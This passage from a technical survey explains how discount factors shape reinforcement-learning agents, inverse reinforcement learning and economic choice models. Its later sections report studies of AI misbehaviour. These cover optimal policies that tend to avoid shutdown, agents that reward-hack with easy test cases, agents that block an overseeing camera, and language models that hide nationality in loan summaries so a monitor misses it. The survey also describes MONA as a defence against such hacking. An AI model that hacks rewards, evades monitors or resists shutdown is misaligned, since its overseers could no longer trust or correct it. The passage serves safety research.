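*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a test that a computer can run. For two discount factors in one environment, the test subtracts the transition probabilities of each action from those of a reference action, in every state. The environment passes if the resulting matrix has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The key example fails because adding the same amount to the rewards for the key and the coin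 never changes a choice. It passes if the agent can also put the key back and return to the start.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of agents is enough when some part of the state changes independently of both the actions and the rest of the state, as the weather might. An extra reward for sunshine would not change what the agents do.

Cao and colleagues tested their result on a random problem with ten states and five actions. Given one policy, at γ = 0.95, six runs of their program all found incorrect rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost exactly. When they added a second policy, at γ = 0.25, the program consistently recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. The two discount factors need to be well apart. In the key example, an error of 0.01 in one measured preference shifts the estimate of d by about 0.015 when the discount factors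 are 0.9 and 0.25, but by 1 when they are 0.9 and 0.89.

Economists face the harder problem of finding the discount factor as well as the payoffs. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) cites earlier proofs that choices alone don't determine the discount factor, and therefore uses variables that affect future payoffs but not current ones. A study of game consoles, for example, used changes in the expected quality of future releases. Such a variable generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values. In the key example, raising the door's reward from 1 to 1.2 would increase the value of taking the key by 0.18 if γ is 0.9, but would not change it if the agent only wants the key. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) restricts the shape of the payoff function instead of using such a variable.

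### What researchers have found inside trained networks

Recent studies of critics find high values for things that look like means to a goal. In *VRAIL*, Kim, Jang and Han (2025) fitted a simple formula to the estimated values in Taxi, a game in which a taxi must pick up and deliver a passenger. The formula gave a high weight to having the passenger on board. Kim and colleagues call this a subgoal, which makes sense because the game rewards delivery. But someone who knew only the weights and assumed a γ′ near 0 would conclude that the agent's goal was to have a passenger on board.

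*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines a PPO agent in Crafter, a survival game where the agent gathers materials and makes tools. The study changes one detail of a situation at a time and records how the critic's estimate changes. Tools and raw materials had a strong effect, which the study explains as a sign of how far the agent has progressed through the episode. An item can change the estimate without being a goal, either because of what the agent can do with it or because it shows which rewards the agent has already collected.

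In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for neurons that predict success. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a language model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. They used temporal-difference learning, so the probe needed a discount factor, which their appendix gives as 0.99999. They chose this number for the probe, so it is not a property of the language model. They used the same value for a second probe whose steps are paragraphs instead of tokens.

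A discount factor this close to 1 hardly shrinks the reward, even for a long answer. At γ = 0.99, the probe would mostly have learned to predict correct answers that were about to end, and it might have selected other neurons.

Fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons in a layer were enough for the prediction. When Xu and colleagues switched off the top 1 per cent in one layer of a seven-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2 to 37.0 per cent. When they switched off the same number of random neurons, accuracy was 77.0 per cent. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations.

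Even if the result holds, it is weak evidence about time preference. The selected neurons overlapped far more than expected by chance with those selected in the same model before reinforcement learning, so they can't simply be a product of the γ used in that training. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had already found signals resembling prediction errors in Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict the next token. Predicting success is also different from wanting it, since a pollster can forecast an election without caring who wins.

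### When the training code gives the discount factor

Researchers who have the training code can look up γ instead of guessing it, which solves the problem of decoding the critic. With γ_C = 0.9, the key's reward correctly comes out as 0. But the same code usually contains the reward too, so these researchers need the critic less.

The code doesn't show whether γ_C is part of the goal, and in many PPO programs it isn't. In the version of the key example where the door's reward comes after seven steps, the same correctly decoded rewards make the coin better at γ = 0.9 and the door better if the score is a plain sum. A researcher therefore needs γ_C to extract the rewards from the critic, and the objective's discount factor to work out which policy the designer would want.

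Some methods deliberately reward means as well as ends. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) start from a guess h at the optimal value function, lower the algorithm's discount factor from γ to γ̃, and add (γ−γ̃)h(s′) to each reward. If the guess is exactly right, the best policy stays the same for every γ̃, by the equivalence derived above. If the guess is off by up to ε, the best policy for the altered problem may lose up to ((1−γ̃)/(1−γ))²ε in value, which is 100ε for γ = 0.99 and γ̃ = 0.9.

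In one of their tests, a simulated arm has to reach a target and receives −1 at every step until it gets there. Their h includes a penalty of 100 times the distance to the target. The standard algorithm, SAC, had difficulty learning the task, while the version with h learned it much faster. Reading that version's critic during training, using the γ̃ in the code, would correctly reveal a reward for being near the target. But Cheng and colleagues added this reward only to speed up learning, and they scored the arm by its undiscounted total of the original rewards. Their method normally raises γ̃ towards γ during training, which gradually removes the added reward. For a one-legged hopping robot, however, the best setting kept γ̃ at about 0.95γ throughout.

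The effect of the critic's discount factor on the policy also depends on how the program uses the critic. *Le Critique* (2026) distinguishes a baseline, which the program subtracts from the observed reward, from a bootstrap target, which stands in for rewards it hasn't yet observed. A baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged. If a critic trained with γ_C = 0.9 served as such a baseline for an actor that learns from undiscounted reward, the critic's values would reflect a discount that had no effect on the direction of the actor's training. Used as a bootstrap target, the same critic would make the actor more short-sighted.

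The critic may also contain different information from the policy. *Le Critique* gives its critic a reference solution that the language model never sees. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs an example in which the features that predict value perfectly are not enough to choose the best action. So a researcher could decode such a critic with the right γ and still not know what the policy responds to.

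## Inferring goals from behaviour when the discounting is misjudged

An observer without access to an agent's critic has to infer the agent's goals from its choices, and that inference depends on the discount factor. Suppose an agent takes a reward of 1 now instead of a different reward twenty steps later. If the agent doesn't discount, the later reward can be at most 1. At γ = 0.99, it could be as large as about 1.2, and at γ = 0.9, about 8.2.

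Inverse reinforcement learning turns this kind of inference into a calculation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes two reasons that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave for it in 2000: to model how people and animals learn, and to find a reward that makes an artificial agent behave well. Any reward that reproduces the behaviour is enough for copying it, but learning what a person values requires picking the right one.

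### The observer's model of behaviour

The observer starts from a behavioural model, which is a function that takes a reward and returns the policy an agent with that reward would follow. The observer then searches for a reward whose policy matches the behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common models:

- Optimality: the agent always takes the best action.
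- Boltzmann rationality: the agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), so better actions are more likely, and a higher β means fewer mistakes.
- Maximal causal entropy: the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its choices, like the agent Cao and colleagues studied.

In the second model, a wrong β does little harm. Doubling β and halving every reward gives the same policy, and halving every reward doesn't change which policies are better.

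All three models also require the observer to supply a γ. Skalse and Abate point out that researchers usually choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and that it is often hard to tell afterwards which γ produced a given policy. Published estimates of the human discount rate vary widely.

### Shaping that is harmless only under one γ

Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, leaves the ranking of policies under γ unchanged. An observer who knows γ therefore can't tell a reward from its shaped versions, and has no need to as long as γ stays the same. But suppose someone uses the shaped reward with another discount factor, γ′. The added term splits into two parts:

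γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ−γ′)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is shaping under γ′, which doesn't change which policies are optimal. The rest is an extra reward for reaching s′. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, this extra reward can outweigh the original rewards however close γ′ is to γ.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, illustrate this with three states. The agent can go from the first state to the last either directly or through the middle one. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 0.5, while the indirect route gives 0 on its first leg and 1 on its second. At γ = 0.95, the indirect route is worth 0.95, so it is better. If Φ is −100 at the middle state and 0 elsewhere, the rewards on the indirect route become −95 and 101. That route is still worth 0.95 at γ = 0.95, but at γ = 0.94 it is worth −0.06,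 so the direct route is better.

Payoffs of −95 and 101 are less contrived than they look, because they describe an investment with a return of about 6 per cent. Whether such an investment is worth making depends on the investor's discount rate.

### The theorem and the distance it uses

To state the result in general, Skalse and Abate need a measure of how far apart two rewards are. Adding up the squared differences between them would be misleading. A reward and the same reward multiplied by 1,000 rank all policies alike but are far apart, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. They use a measure called the STARC distance, which takes three steps:

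1. For each reward, consider every version that differs from it only by shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average. Choose the version whose squared values have the smallest sum.
2. Divide that version by its length, the square root of the sum, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated rewards, but their formula puts two rewards at right angles about 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is still a large error. If someone optimises the wrong reward, the true return they lose, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the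 distance.

The theorem concerns an observer who assumes a discount factor of γ₁ when the agent's behaviour comes from the same kind of model with a discount factor of γ₂. It requires that shaping under the model's own discount factor never changes the behaviour, which is true of all three common models. The environment must also contain at least one state where the choice of action affects what happens next. If γ₁ and γ₂ differ at all, the observer is not guaranteed to infer a reward within any distance below 0.5 of the true one. This holds for any discount factor γ₃ used to measure the distance.

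Since γ₁ and γ₂ differ, at least one of them differs from γ₃. The proof uses a reward R† that consists only of shaping under that discount factor but affects the ranking of policies under γ₃. An agent with that discount factor is indifferent between all policies whether its reward is R† or −R†, so it behaves the same way in both cases. Under γ₃, however, the two rewards are at distance 1.

If γ₁ differs from γ₃, the observer's model can't separate R† from −R† even when it models the agent correctly. Skalse and Abate's definition of a robust model rules this out. If γ₂ differs from γ₃, two agents with opposite rewards produce the same data, and no single inferred reward can be closer than 0.5 to both of their rewards.

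In 2023, Skalse and Abate had proved an all-or-nothing version, which concerns whether the inferred reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. They presumed then that a nearly correct γ would lead to nearly correct optimal policies, but the later theorem shows that this isn't guaranteed. They also prove that a small error in the assumed transition probabilities can be as harmful.

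### When a wrong γ matters in practice

The theorem describes the worst case, since one badly chosen pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. The agents in the proof are indifferent between all policies under their own discount factor, which is rare among real agents. In the three-state example, where the agent had a definite preference, Φ had to be 100 to shift a value by 1 when γ was wrong by 0.01. An observer who can rule out large costs followed by slightly larger gains can therefore tolerate a small error in γ. Skalse and Abate suggest this kind of restriction on the possible rewards, but warn that it must not exclude the true reward.

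Their 2023 paper gives an extreme case, where the observer knows that only one transition carries reward. They argue that the discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are optimal. This is true in a maze without chance events, but if a short route works half the time and a long one always works, the best choice depends on γ.

The theorem also compares rewards under one common discount factor. An observer who infers a reward with the wrong γ₁ and plans with the same γ₁ still gets the right policy until the environment changes, as with the key and the jammed door. The error also appears when someone combines the inferred reward with another discount factor, as a designer would do to build a machine that helps people act more patiently than they do by themselves.

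### A gym membership

Strotz showed that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind, so no constant γ describes people who make plans and then abandon them. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example of someone who discounts hyperbolically, weighting a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t). The person can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (reward 0). After buying, they can exercise (−16) and then enjoy the results (30), or go home without exercising.

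Before buying, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

which is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership and it is time to exercise, the rest of the plan is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

and going home is better. What the person does depends on how they deal with this conflict, and Skalse and Abate define three types of agent:

- A resolute agent keeps to the preferences it had at the start. It buys the membership and exercises.
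- A naive agent makes the best plan from wherever it is and assumes it will follow through. It buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices correctly. It knows it wouldn't exercise, so it goes home without buying.

With a constant γ, all three would behave identically. They would buy and exercise if γ were above about 0.59, and otherwise go home at once. No constant γ makes buying and then going home the best policy for these rewards. An observer who assumes a constant γ must therefore either attribute the naive person's behaviour to random mistakes or infer different rewards.

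Someone who has the same weights because of an unknown risk of dying, as in Sozou's account, would exercise. Once they have survived the first step, their chance of surviving the next is two thirds, so exercising is worth −16 + 20 = 4.

### Two people with the same behaviour

Skalse and Abate build a noisy version of each type, modelled on Boltzmann rationality, and ask what an observer can learn by watching it forever. They assume that the task always ends within a fixed number of steps. For the naive and sophisticated types, the observer can determine the reward only up to a generalised form of potential shaping, which lowers the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. Unlike shaping with a constant γ, this form has no simple formula, but one can calculate it by working backwards from the end of the task.

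The gym example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose an observer knows that a person is naive and uses the weights 1/(1+t). These two sets of rewards predict exactly the same behaviour:

| Possible goal | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy the results | Best plan without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | Buy and exercise (total 13) |
| Having a membership | 1 | −1 | 0 | Buy and go home (total 1) |

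In both cases, buying is worth 1 at the start and exercising is worth −1 at the gym, while going home is worth 0. If the person's choices are noisy, with β = 1, they buy the membership about 73 per cent of the time and, once they have it, exercise about 27 per cent of the time. We could not tell from any number of visits whether the person wants to get fit but keeps giving in to the temptation to go home, or likes having a membership and never wanted to exercise.

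Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Let d(1) be the weight the agent gives to a reward one step away, relative to an immediate one. For any constant γ other than d(1) and any reward function, there is another reward function that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under γ. This holds for all three types, in any environment of the kind they consider where some action changes the chance of reaching some later state. With the weights 1/(1+t), d(1) is 0.5, so the result covers every γ except 0.5. A companion theorem covers γ = 0.5, but only for some environments.

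The observer in this theorem knows the agent's discount function. The problem arises because the observer wants to know what would be best under a different kind of discounting from the one that produced the behaviour.

Choices in a changed environment can help distinguish people with different goals who behave the same way in the original one. A sophisticated person who wants to get fit goes home at once, just as a person with no interest in the gym would, whose rewards are −1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 afterwards. If the gym offered a contract that forced its members to exercise, the first person would sign, because the plan is worth 1 to them when they can't abandon it, while the second would refuse, because the contract would be worth −1.5 to them.

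### Is the goal the plan or the lapse?

The person prefers to exercise when at home but not when at the gym, so even an observer who knew all the rewards would have to decide which preference to count as the goal. The undiscounted total of 13 is a third candidate, and it doesn't always lead to the same choice as the plan. If enjoying the results were worth 26 instead of 30, the plan would be worth −0.33 at the start, so the person wouldn't intend to exercise, though the total would still be positive, at 9.

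Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, take undiscounted utilities to represent what people value. They treat hyperbolic discounting as a bias that can make people act against those values. Their motivating example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could correctly predict every cigarette this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

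Their program compares many possible agents, which differ in their utilities, beliefs about the world, amount of noise and discount parameter k, and in whether they are naive, sophisticated or time-consistent. It calculates how likely each agent would be to act as observed, then updates the probability of each agent by Bayes' rule. Every restaurant in their examples has an immediate utility and a delayed one, so a donut can be tempting on arrival even if it is worth less overall.

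In one example, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian cafe but stops at a donut shop on the way, although another branch of the shop is closer to where she started. If she simply preferred donuts, she would have gone to the closer branch, and if she simply preferred the cafe, she wouldn't have stopped. The program infers either that Alice's choices are very noisy or that she is naive and values the cafe somewhat more than donuts, but not enough to resist them when she passes the shop. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid passing the shop.

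In another example, the same person chooses donuts twice and once takes the longer route to the cafe. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe. A version without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the trip to the cafe as noise. When Evans and colleagues asked 50 people, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly divided.

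This experiment tests whether the program reasons as people do, not whether it finds true preferences, since there was no real diner to confirm them. Evans and colleagues call for other standards of evaluation. Another group, told nothing about the diner's earlier choices or knowledge, gave explanations based on mistaken beliefs or plain preferences more often than ones based on temptation.

Treating the discount as a bias applies the device reading to people, since the discount then helps to explain the behaviour but isn't part of the goal. A program's designer can confirm this reading by stating how they score policies, but a person's behaviour alone can't confirm it, because an observer can always attribute the same choices to different combinations of values and biases. Skalse and Abate cite a related 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations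 isn't enough to separate values from biases. The smoker's stated wish to quit and the gym member's willingness to sign a binding contract add evidence beyond the choices themselves, and both favour the plan. An observer has little reason to infer bias when someone buys donuts without regret and would pay nothing to avoid the shop.

People also learn about their own lapses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that work such as Evans and colleagues' assumes a fixed policy. After paying for several unused gym memberships, a naive person may become sophisticated and stop buying them. An observer who assumes a fixed policy could mistake this for a loss of interest in fitness.

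### What economists need to know besides choices

Economists met the same problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which they use to estimate preferences from decisions such as when to replace a machine. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), the two fields use the same underlying model, in which an agent chooses better actions with higher probability. John Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, proved that choices alone don't determine the discount factor. As with a critic's values, some set of payoffs fits the data at any γ below 1, so no data on choices can show that the assumed γ is wrong. Many economists set γ to a plausible value such as 0.95.

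Even with γ fixed, economists need a further assumption to determine the payoffs. They often set the payoff of one reference action in each state to zero. No data could refute this choice, but it can change what the model predicts about new situations. In the gym example, the reference action can be going home in the first two states and must be enjoying the results in the third, where it is the only action. Setting these payoffs to zero gives the second row of the table, where the person likes having a membership and gets nothing from exercise.

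To recover γ, economists assume that some variable affects only future payoffs, as in the game-console study. Medicare's drug insurance provides another such exclusion restriction. In the data that *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* describes, patients paid 25 per cent of their drug costs while their spending for the year was between 275 and 2,510 dollars, and then the full cost up to 5,726 dollars. A patient who ignores the future cuts back only after reaching 2,510 dollars, while one who looks ahead cuts back earlier if they expect to reach that limit before the end of the year. The drug is equally useful on either side of the limit, so when patients cut back is evidence about γ. Similarly, drivers collecting loyalty points at petrol stations buy fuel more often as they get closer to a reward, although the fuel is no more useful to them than before.

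Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord, who wrote that paper, explain why such a restriction may leave several possible values of γ. Let x₁ and x₂ be two states with the same current payoff for an action. Let p be the probability of taking that action and p₀ the probability of taking the reference action. Then

ln(p(x₁)/p₀(x₁)) − ln(p(x₂)/p₀(x₂)) = γ · D(γ)

The left side is the observed difference in behaviour. D(γ) measures how much more the action improves the agent's prospects in x₁ than in x₂, and it depends on γ because those prospects include later periods. A small γ with a large difference in prospects can therefore produce the same behaviour as a large γ with a small difference. In their example, with three states and two actions, the left side is 0.04, and both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 solve the equation. A person with γ = 0.34 cares little about anything beyond the next period, while a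 person with γ = 0.95 has an effective horizon of 20 periods.

The equation has only one solution in some problems, such as deciding when to replace a machine, where replacing it next period erases the effect of having waited. D then doesn't depend on γ, so the solution is unique as long as D isn't zero. If the effect of a choice takes n periods to disappear, the equation has at most n solutions. Abbring and Daljord also recommend using several exclusion restrictions at once. Each may have several solutions, but the true γ must solve them all. If no value does, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

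Recent work estimates payoffs and discounting together under other assumptions. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* uses shape restrictions that have long been used in models of one-off choices. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) models people who lapse with two discount factors, β and δ. An immediate reward has weight 1 and a reward t steps away has weight βδᵗ, so a β below 1 represents an extra preference for the present. Identifying both factors requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

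With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the plan to join the gym and exercise is worth 6 to the person at home, but exercising is worth −1 once they are at the gym. An economist who estimated β and δ correctly could predict that they would leave without exercising. A digital assistant that served this person would still need someone to decide whether β is part of the person's goal. If it is, the assistant should let them go home. If it isn't, exercising is worth 14, and the assistant should urge them to stay.

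## Short horizons chosen for safety

The designer of an artificial agent can choose its discount factor instead of inferring it, and some safety researchers propose choosing a very low one. An agent that gives no weight to tomorrow's reward gains nothing by preparing a trick today for use tomorrow. The proposal works only if γ shapes what the trained agent pursues, not just how the program estimates values. Setting a low γ doesn't guarantee this, since a program can combine a discounted critic with an undiscounted actor.

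### Patience and power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, examine which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They take any reward function and form every variant that can be made by swapping its rewards between states. One action tends to be optimal over another if it does better in at least as many of these variants as it does worse.

Suppose an agent can enter either a shutdown state, which it never leaves, or a hall. From the hall it must go to one of three rooms, where it can stay forever. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that maximises average reward compares the shutdown state with the best room. The shutdown state and the three rooms are all equally likely to have the highest reward of the four, so shutdown is optimal with probability 1/4.

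With discounting, the hall's reward counts as well. Let x be the reward of the shutdown state, h that of the hall and m that of the best room. Shutdown is optimal when

x > (1−γ)h + γm

The probability that x exceeds a given number y between 0 and 1 is 1−y. Since h averages 1/2 and m averages 3/4, shutdown is optimal with probability 1/2 − γ/4. If the agent must pass through ten corridor states instead of a single hall, the probability is 1/2 − γ¹⁰/4.

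| γ | Shutdown optimal, one hall | Shutdown optimal, ten-state corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 49.98% |
| 0.9 | 27.5% | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 25.3% | 27.4% |
| Average reward | 25% | 25% |

A low γ makes the agent much less likely to avoid shutdown when the benefit of staying on comes late. When the benefit comes after one step, the agent still clearly tends to avoid shutdown, even at γ = 0.5.

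The theorems of Turner and colleagues cover both situations. For average reward, they prove that optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of final states or cycles, and tend not to stay forever in any given state. A shutdown state leads nowhere else, so these policies tend to avoid it. Another theorem holds for every γ from 0 to 1 but requires more symmetry. The futures available after one action must include a copy of every future available after the other, with the same timing. The hall example doesn't qualify, because the agent reaches shutdown a step earlier than the rooms. It would qualify if the agent also had to pass through a hall before shutdown, and staying on would then tend to be optimal at any γ.

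They also define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from the next step on:

POWER(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The average is over possible reward functions R, and V* is the best discounted value under each. In the example, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2 and the single hall has 3/4, whatever γ is. The start of the ten-state corridor has a power of about 0.73 at γ = 0.99 but barely more than 0.5 at γ = 0.5. Lowering γ therefore reduces the power of states whose options are far away, relative to states whose options are nearby.

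Because power varies continuously with γ, an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding result for optimal behaviour to future work. Their statement that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture.

All the theorems concern optimal policies in problems with finitely many states, and trained networks are rarely optimal. Counting every rearrangement equally also assumes that designers choose rewards at random, although they usually try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits and expect their main conclusions to carry over to learned policies. The theorems give a reason to worry about highly capable, patient agents, but they don't show that training with a low γ produces an impatient one.

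### One step at a time, with an overseer's approval

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. Training with γ = 0 removes any incentive for hacks that need preparation, but also for useful preparation. For example, if an agent with γ = 0 can either take a coin worth 0.5 or fetch a key to open a door worth 1, it takes the coin and never learns to fetch the key.

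Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, restore the useful part through an overseer. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, training maximises only

r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. An overseer who knows about the door can give an approval of 1 for taking the key, and the agent then takes it even though it receives no credit for what happens later. The overseer has to judge the action without observing its consequences.

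If r_A equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy, choosing the action with the highest r_I + r_A is optimal for the whole task. This is Pitis's result that some reward makes an agent with γ = 0 behave optimally. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if r_A is instead the value of the next state when an expert takes over, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. Someone who watched such an agent fetch keys and open doors could not tell that its γ was 0. The agent's foresight comes from the overseer and extends only to plans the overseer thinks will work.

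Farquhar and colleagues describe the safety benefit in terms of control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if its action can affect the quantity that training maximises by changing that variable. An ordinary agent has such an incentive on every later state and reward, whereas an agent trained with MONA has one only on the current step's result, reward and approval. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action, but not by setting up a trick that would raise later rewards.

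### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

In the first of the paper's three test environments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten test cases for a programming problem and then writes a program. Another copy of the model scores the test cases for correctness, but not for how well they cover the problem. The program's score is the share of these test cases it passes, and this score counts ten times as much as the score for the test cases.

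Suppose the overseer gives thorough test cases a score of 1 and trivial ones 0.5, and the agent's program passes 60 per cent of the thorough ones and all the trivial ones. The thorough test cases then total 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, and the trivial ones 0.05 + 1 = 1.05. Ordinary training favours the trivial ones, while MONA compares only 0.1 with 0.05 and favours the thorough ones. Discounting the program's score wouldn't help much, because the trivial test cases have the higher total for any γ above 0.125.

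Over ten runs of each method, ordinarily trained agents learned to write test cases that were correct but too easy. They received more reward in training than the MONA agents, but their programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The prompt described the model as a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, which left room for improvement in training. Farquhar and colleagues believe the prompt affected what the agents explored.

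The loan environment tests for hidden messages. The model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepts or rejects it based only on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the correct decision matches the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and their nationality every time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality.

Agents with ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. In one example, the agent described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English instead of Welsh. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, these agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores didn't change. The MONA agents also scored close to the best possible without nationality. The monitor may have contributed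 little to these results, which were much the same in an experiment where Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them.

Camera Dropbox is a small grid world where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera and push in two. Each box earns 1 and each step subtracts 0.01. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so a second box is always worth the time. An agent that was trained with approval and planned one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it could do the task at some horizon without blocking the camera.

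*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports PPO results from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, hacking occurred in 0.0 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent.

Heath then replaced the exact approval with approval that a program had learned from examples. The best version never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and attributes the failures to too little training. An agent that seldom completes the task has few chances to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence about learned approval. Heath's approval also came from a predictor of hacking, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise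 the hack.

Heath's code keeps the original setting of γ = 1 and makes training short-sighted by cutting each episode into pieces as long as the chosen horizon. Anyone who looked only at γ would think the MONA agent was perfectly patient. Farquhar and colleagues count it as an advantage that rewards beyond the cut have no direct influence at all. With discounting, a large enough reward always matters, however distant it is. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 1,000 ten steps away still counts for 0.98.

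### What the short horizon costs, and what it leaves open

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. An agent trained with MONA almost always collects less of the measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, so the method is worth using only where that reward is a poor guide to what the designer wants. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' hacks.

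MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, the agent could write a program that recognises each test case and returns the expected answer. An agent may also begin a longer hack by accident if the preparation earns approval for other reasons.

The overseer can undo the protection by basing approval on results. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from the rewritten application, and used that decision's score as approval. The agent still trained on one step at a time, but it learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. The later outcome had become part of the immediate reward, so γ = 0 no longer excluded it. In the extreme case, an overseer who waits for the real outcome and passes it back as approval recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

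### Selection outside the update

Later rewards can also influence training even when neither the reward nor the approval includes them. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained learners with γ = 0 in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where each learner plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
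|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1. A learner that ignores the next step should defect, so Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as a failure of the test. The learners almost always passed when trained on their own.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate by training many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst 20 per cent of learners with copies of the best 20 per cent, judged by their reward on the last of those steps. When the population was large and T was small, the learners often cooperated, although each one's own update still used γ = 0.

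A short calculation shows how the two processes pull in opposite directions. If a learner cooperates with probability c at every step, its average reward is

c − c/2 − 1/2 = (c − 1)/2

The first term is the benefit of having cooperated on the previous step, and the second is the reward lost by cooperating now. The learner's own update responds only to the loss, so it lowers c. The selection compares whole learners, and one with a high c has usually cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to have a higher reward and be copied. Even with γ set to 0, rewards excluded from the learner's update can still affect which learners' parameters survive.

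To find the cause, Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection with an outer update that maximised the total reward over T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T exceeded 1, so a longer horizon in the outer process is enough to produce it. But population-based training led to cooperation even at T = 1. They suspect this was due to the correlation in the calculation above, in which a learner's present policy is evidence of what it did one step earlier.

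A similar correlation can lead a learner with γ = 0 to act as if it valued future reward, even without an outer process. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, which estimated the value of each action by its average immediate reward and took a random action 10 per cent of the time. Because the learner usually repeated its last action, most of its cooperation followed cooperation and earned 0, while much of its defection followed defection and earned −0.5. In 10 of 30 runs, the two estimates stayed close together and the learner mostly cooperated. These runs used a specially chosen starting point, without which the learner always defected.

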